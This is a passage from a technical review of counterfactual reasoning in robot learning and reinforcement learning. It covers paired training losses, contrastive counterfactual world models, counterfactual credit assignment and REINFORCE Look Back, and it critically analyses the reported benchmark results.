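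Pairing helped more on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, whose demonstrations already show the same instructions in different scenes. Without any new data, the paired loss raised the share of runs that completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, although each method was trained only once. The paired demonstrations came from separate occasions, so they did not share hidden noise. If pairing works with such data, it does not need counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

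#### Which variety helps

In a test on a real robot arm, each policy learned from 400 demonstrations and then had to pick up objects from positions it had not seen. Policies succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when all the demonstrations used one layout, 30 when they were divided among four layouts, and 35 when training also used the paired loss. This is good evidence that variety helped, rather than the amount of data, since people physically rearranged the objects and recorded a new demonstration each time.

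But not every kind of variety helps. In an early version of the simulated experiment, mirroring scenes from front to back cut success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. The important objects stayed in similar parts of the camera image, which made it hard for the policy to select the right action. Mirroring the scenes and also moving the objects slightly solved the problem.

The benefit is also limited to what the examples vary. When the instruction named a new destination, the retrained policy wrongly used the old one in 3 of 30 runs, compared with 29 of 30 for the standard policy. When the instruction named a new object, the retrained policy still picked up the bowl, because every training instruction in that group had mentioned the same bowl. Chen and colleagues describe CAST, a 2025 method that might help with this because it keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction and the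 action.

They did not compare mirrored scenes with randomly rearranged ones. Random layouts would also make the same instruction require different actions, and could work just as well if the cameras showed the difference clearly. Another 2025 method, RoCoDA, already combines CoDA-style recombination with changes in geometry and appearance.

### Telling imagined futures apart

The paired loss adds up two separate errors, but a loss can also compare two outcomes directly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, use such a loss to train a world model for robots that cannot see everything. Suppose one push moves an object behind a screen within reach and another misses it, but the camera image is the same either way. A model trained to predict images may treat the two futures as identical, and a planner that relies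 on it will choose badly.

From each recorded situation, their method tries 64 sequences of actions. The model turns each imagined future i into a list of numbers c_i, and the simulator supplies the true outcome, such as where the hidden object ended up. A contrastive term then makes futures with the same outcome more alike and futures with different outcomes less alike:

−log [ Σ_same exp(sim(c_i, c_j)/τ) / Σ_all exp(sim(c_i, c_j)/τ) ]

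Here sim measures the similarity of two futures, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. The sum in the numerator covers futures with the same outcome as i, and the sum in the denominator also includes futures chosen for contrast. Zhou and Zhang choose difficult contrasts: different actions from the same situation, futures that look alike but end differently, and futures that the model predicts well but values differently.

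The full method succeeded in 74.6% of attempts at pushing a hidden object and 78.9% of attempts at a maze with repetitive corridors. The best of five other world models managed 65.1% and 67.3%. Removing parts of the method gave these results:

| Version | Hidden object | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Without contrasts from the same situation | 70.2% | 72.4% |
| Without contrasts between futures that look alike | 67.5% | 69.1% |
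| Random contrasts only | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| Best other model | 65.1% | 67.3% |

Random contrasts gave about 30% of the gain, so the choice of contrasts mattered. However, the method was also trained on true outcomes from the simulator. Zhou and Zhang note that they did not give any other model these labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the contrastive term.

They also made the maze's corridors harder to tell apart than in the main test. Success fell to 66% for the full method and 55% for the best other model, a drop of 12 or 13 points for each. Since the change harmed both about equally, the full method's lead reflects better performance in general, not greater resistance to the change.

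Despite its name, the resulting world model can be used to answer only level 2 questions, like ordinary world models. Zhou and Zhang do not claim to have learned a structural causal model. The training data could still contain level 3 information through contrasts from the same situation. If the simulator runs two actions from the same saved state, the hidden object is in the same place for both, so the outcomes are paired data. Removing these contrasts lowered performance by 4 to 7 points, less than removing the contrasts between futures that look alike.

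One could test whether the pairing matters by training two copies of the model with the same number of contrasts and the same outcome labels. In the first copy's contrasts, both actions would start from the same hidden state. In the second copy's, the simulator would draw a new hidden state for the second action, consistent with what the robot had seen. Both copies would get equally varied data and the same level 2 information, so if only the first became more robust, the gain would have to come from level 3 content. None of the studies of robots, games or language described here includes such a control.

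## Does comparing past actions with their alternatives improve learning?

Counterfactuals can also help an agent judge how much of a result to credit to its own action and how much to luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with strangers and makes several mistakes, but wins because her partner Megan, a strong player, scores the winning goal. If Alice reinforced whatever she did before a win, she would become more likely to repeat her mistakes. She would learn more by asking how the same game, with the same Megan, would have gone if she had played differently.

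### Skill, luck and baselines

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy after each trial. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x, and let G be the return, meaning the total reward that follows. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the parameters in proportion to

(G − b) · ∇ log π(a|x)

The second factor, the score, is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline b is usually the average return from state x. An action becomes more likely if it does better than the baseline and less likely if it does worse.

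Subtracting a baseline b reduces noise without changing the average update. The scores of the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, because one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. The baseline's contribution therefore averages to zero, provided that b doesn't depend on the action just taken, though it may depend on luck.

A game that Mesnard and colleagues use shows how much this can matter. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which later opens a door worth 1 point. In between, it collects ten apples. In half of the episodes each apple is worth 10 points, and in the other half each is worth 1. An agent that always collects every apple gets these returns:

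| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 101 | 11 |
| Without the key | 100 | 10 |

An agent that has never picked up the key has an average return of 55. Relative to this baseline, picking up the key gives a return of +46 in a lucky episode and −44 in an unlucky one, while ignoring it gives +45 or −45.

Suppose the agent compares an episode with the key to one without it. If the apples' value is drawn separately for each episode, the difference is 1 point half the time, 91 points a quarter of the time and −89 points a quarter of the time. The average is correct, but the agent would need about 16,000 such comparisons to reduce the standard error to half a point. If the apples have the same value in both episodes, the difference is always 1 point.

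People who run simulations have long compared different actions while holding the random factors fixed, a technique called common random numbers. Without a simulator to replay those factors, an agent has to infer them from what happened, as in abduction.

### Replaying episodes and looking back

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) introduced counterfactually guided policy search. The method infers the hidden noise in a recorded episode, uses a model of the environment to replay the episode with other actions, and improves the policy on the replays. They tested it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. At each step, every tile had a 90% chance of appearing empty, so the agent saw little of the level.

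The hidden noise here was the level's layout. A model that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable puzzles, which made poor training material. Layouts inferred from a whole recorded episode were reliable, and training on them led to a better policy. They also worked better than layouts inferred from the first observation alone.

The method is robust to a model that is wrong about how often each layout occurs. But Buesing and colleagues did not change the environment between training and testing. They also gave the method the true rules of the game and trained the inference step on the true layouts, which an agent outside a simulator would not have.

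Counterfactual credit assignment, developed by Mesnard and colleagues, does not need a model of the environment. One network extracts features from the whole episode that help to predict the return, such as the value of an apple. A second network predicts the agent's action from those features, and training penalises the first network when its features make the action easier to predict. Ideally, the features then reflect only luck, and the baseline is computed from them. In the key game, the baseline becomes 100 in lucky episodes and 10 in unlucky ones, so subtracting it from the return leaves 1 for picking up the key and 0 for ignoring it.

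If the features are independent of the action in a given state, the average update is still correct, and the baseline is, on average, at least as close to the return as an ordinary baseline is. But if the features reveal the action, the agent may attribute every outcome to chance and learn nothing. In the game where the apples' values varied, a standard method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method solved the task much sooner. Both methods solved the game when every apple was worth 1 point.

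The independence condition also makes the counterfactual easy to calculate. The agent can estimate the return another action would have produced by averaging that action's returns in other episodes with the same features. This is a level 2 quantity, as with the visible coin, but here the agent observes the relevant facts only after acting.

### REINFORCE Look Back

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use a counterfactual world model to generate the alternatives and use their returns as baselines. Their method, REINFORCE Look Back, works as follows:

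1. Record one real trajectory.
2. From a state on that trajectory, generate m − 1 branches. In each branch, the policy chooses its actions afresh, and the model predicts their results under the noise of the real trajectory.
3. For each of the m trajectories, use the average return of the others as the baseline.
4. Update the policy with the average over the whole group.

The update from one such group is

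(1/m) Σ_j (G_j − b_j) ∇ log π(a_j|x), where b_j is the average of the other m − 1 returns

and the full method adds up these updates over the steps of the real trajectory.

Suppose a group of four has two trajectories with the key and two without, and the apples are worth 1 in all four. The returns are 11, 11, 10 and 10, so picking up the key gets a weight of +0.67 and ignoring it gets −0.67. The closest existing method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), uses the same formula but draws random events separately for each trajectory. If only the two trajectories without the key had the valuable apples, the returns would be 11, 11, 100 and 100, and picking up the key would get a weight of −59.3.

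#### Why a false counterfactual can be good enough

Since experience does not determine the coupling, the counterfactual world model may have the wrong one. Kim and colleagues prove that a wrong coupling does not bias the average update, because each branch, considered alone, follows the environment's true probabilities, and no trajectory's baseline depends on its own choice of action. Both facts hold for any structural causal model that gives the right level 2 answers.

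The two lamp machines show why. Suppose the agent earns 1 point when the lamp lights, and it currently chooses each switch position half the time. Both positions light the lamp in half of the runs, so the correct average update is zero. With machine A's coupling, the lamp would have done the same at the other position, so the agent never updates. With machine B's coupling, the lamp would have done the opposite, so the agent credits whichever position lights the lamp in that run. These updates favor each position equally often, so they cancel out on average.

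Machine A's coupling is better for training even if the agent really has machine B. In groups of one real run and one branch, A's coupling gives updates with no noise, while B's gives updates with twice the variance that independent runs would give. The benefit to training therefore depends on how the coupling pairs outcomes, not on whether it correctly describes what would have happened.

Kim and colleagues tested several couplings in RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims against a current to reach a reward. All gave almost exactly the right average update. Each roughly halved the variance compared with RLOO when the policy was close to the best one, but none made a consistent difference when the policy chose actions at random.

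#### When luck outweighs interaction

Sharing luck reduces variance only if the luck affects different actions similarly. Kim and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Let V(u) be the return under noise u, averaged over the policy's choices of action. The standard deviation of V(u) across the noise is σ_luck. The remainder, G − V(u), is how much better or worse particular actions do under that noise. The interaction between action and luck, σ_inter, is the standard deviation of this remainder across the noise, for the actions where that standard deviation is largest.

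In the key game, σ_luck is 45 and σ_inter is 0, because the key is worth 1 point whatever the apples are worth. In machine B, σ_luck is 0 and σ_inter is 0.5, because the coin decides only which position is better. The new method is sure to have lower variance than RLOO if

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter

For groups of four, a conservative threshold is luck about 3.8 times as large as the interaction, but the new method can have lower variance than RLOO with less luck than that. In a test with two actions, one source of noise added luck and another decided which action was better. The new method had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO with no luck, the same variance when luck was 1.58 times as large as the interaction, and 0.35 times the variance when luck was three times as large.

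Larger groups do not always help. All trajectories in a group share the same random events, so for a fixed total number of trajectories, larger groups mean fewer independent samples of those events. In one experiment, groups of four to eight trajectories gave the least noise.

### Learning the counterfactual world model

Kim and colleagues argue that a counterfactual world model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one. In a running game with random obstacles, an ordinary world model has to learn which obstacles appear and how often. A counterfactual world model receives the actual next frame, including its obstacles, and only has to predict where a different action would have put the runner.

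They prove a version of this for paired data. If the true counterfactual model is among a finite set Ω of candidates, the expected error after N training pairs is at most (1 + log|Ω|)/N, however complicated the noise is. An ordinary world model that learns from the same number of transitions has to estimate the distribution of the noise, so in the worst case its error grows with the number of values the noise can take and eventually exceeds this bound. The argument applies to noise that the observed transition reveals. It doesn't help with a gamble the agent declined, because the agent saw nothing that reveals the outcome.

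The models being compared also have different uses. A counterfactual world model needs an observed outcome, so it cannot replace an ordinary world model for planning.

Kim and colleagues also build a counterfactual world model from a diffusion model, using ordinary recordings instead of paired data. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Theirs predicts the next frame of a game from earlier frames and an action. To obtain a counterfactual, they run the steps backwards from the observed frame to recover its starting noise (abduction), change the action (action), and run the steps forwards again (prediction). The recordings don't determine the coupling, but any coupling consistent with the environment is sufficient.

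In practice, running the steps backwards does not recover the noise exactly. A classifier given the recovered noise was 98% accurate at identifying which of three actions the agent had taken. Information about the action could therefore have leaked into the baseline, a problem that Mesnard and colleagues warn about. However, the leak did not seem to affect the finished images. A classifier that saw the counterfactual frame identified the original action 53.4% of the time, no better than one that saw only the preceding frame and the new action (54.8%).

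### The two bandit experiments

The first experiment adapts a bandit task from Mesnard and colleagues. The agent sees a whole number from −10 to 10 and should answer with the same number. Random noise is added to its answer, and the reward falls with the square of the resulting error.

When the noise had a standard deviation of 30, updates based on true counterfactuals had about one-twelfth the variance of RLOO updates. At 60, they had about one forty-fifth, and with almost no noise the variances were equal. After 10 million interactions at a noise level of 30, the average reward was −15.0 with the new method and −38.9 with RLOO, where 0 is the best possible. At 60, the averages were −25.5 and −56.9.

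Learning with a learned counterfactual world model worked as well as learning with the true counterfactuals, whereas RLOO did worse with an ordinary world model than with true simulations. The counterfactual model had an advantage because it learned from paired data and the noise was easy to recover.

In the second experiment, up to 60 agents each face their own copy of the problem, but all receive the same reward, based on their combined errors. For each agent, the other agents' choices are a matter of luck, as Megan's skill is for Alice. An ordinary world model has to predict the others' contributions, whereas a counterfactual one can infer their total from the observed reward.

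With 60 agents and groups of four, each estimate using true counterfactuals requires 181 runs of the environment, and counterfactual credit assignment performed better than REINFORCE Look Back for the same number of runs. With learned models, each estimate required only one real run, and REINFORCE Look Back performed better.

### The Dinosaur Game

The largest experiment uses the running game built into the Chrome browser. Kim and colleagues modified it so that a dinosaur must jump over cacti and low birds, duck under middle birds and stand still for high ones. The policy sees only images. They trained each method 15 times and tested each resulting policy on 100 episodes, which ended at the first collision or after 375 decisions. These are the averages, with standard deviations across the 15 runs:

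| Method | Obstacles hit | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7.57% ± 3.47 | 72.4 ± 18.6 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 9.53% ± 14.65 | 89.7 ± 31.7 |
| RLOO, true simulations | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| REINFORCE Look Back, true counterfactuals | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO, learned world model | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| REINFORCE Look Back, learned counterfactual world model | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

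The new method appears to halve the collision rate, both with true simulations and with learned models. But the standard deviations for RLOO are almost twice its averages. Collision rates cannot be negative, so with a spread that large, at least one run of each RLOO version must have hit more than 30% of obstacles. For example, the figures for RLOO with true simulations would result if 14 runs hit about 3.6% of obstacles and one hit about 59%.

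A typical RLOO run was probably not much worse than a typical run of the new method, though other patterns would also fit the results. The difference between the averages is about 1.1 times its standard error, with or without learned models. The new method's clearer benefit is consistency, since none of its 15 runs with true counterfactuals can have failed badly. Its advantage over plain REINFORCE is also clear, because REINFORCE did worse on average and its results were less spread out than RLOO's.

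Measurements of the updates support this explanation. At three stages of training, sharing luck in the simulator reduced their variance by 27% to 60% compared with RLOO. Most of this gain disappeared with the learned counterfactual model, whose updates had about the same variance as RLOO's at the first stage and 8% and 20% less at the other two. The learned model needed only one real trajectory per group instead of four, but each update took about ten times as much computing time as with the simulator.

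Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that does not use counterfactuals, hit 3.27% of obstacles, with a standard deviation of 0.86. So counterfactuals were not necessary for good performance in this game, although the new method's results varied less between runs when it had true counterfactuals.

Kim and colleagues also tested two tasks with delayed rewards. In a simplified key game, the new method with a learned model succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 98.1% for PPO. In the other task, where the agent makes choices in several contexts and learns the results later, the new method succeeded 99.99% of the time, compared with 93.6% for RLOO with a learned world model. Both methods made the same number of updates from the same number of real episodes, so the difference is good evidence that the counterfactual model helped.

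### Faster learning towards the same goal

None of these experiments, including those in the appendices, tests a policy in a changed environment. The Dinosaur Game's test episodes use new sequences of obstacles, but the rules and the mix of obstacles are the same as in training.

There is also no theoretical reason to expect a more robust policy. REINFORCE Look Back and RLOO both estimate how to increase the expected reward in the training environment. When their estimates are unbiased, they differ only in noise, which affects how quickly and reliably an agent learns. With limited training, a less noisy method may produce a better policy, which may also do better in other environments, but training for longer could have the same effect.

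The counterfactuals do not become part of the policy. If an agent trained this way on machine B with a fair coin, it would still have no reason to prefer either switch position. If someone then swapped the coin, the agent's policy would do no better than one trained with RLOO, even if the agent's counterfactual world model had the right coupling.

That model might still help the agent relearn. If high birds became more common in the Dinosaur Game, an ordinary world model would keep generating the old mix of obstacles until someone retrained it. A counterfactual world model takes the obstacles from what the agent has just seen, so it could stay accurate as long as the obstacles were of familiar kinds. Kim and colleagues prove a related result, that a diffusion model can give exact counterfactuals even if its noise distribution is wrong, provided the model is otherwise correct. The agent would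 still have to gather new experience and update its policy after the change, but it might need fewer real episodes.
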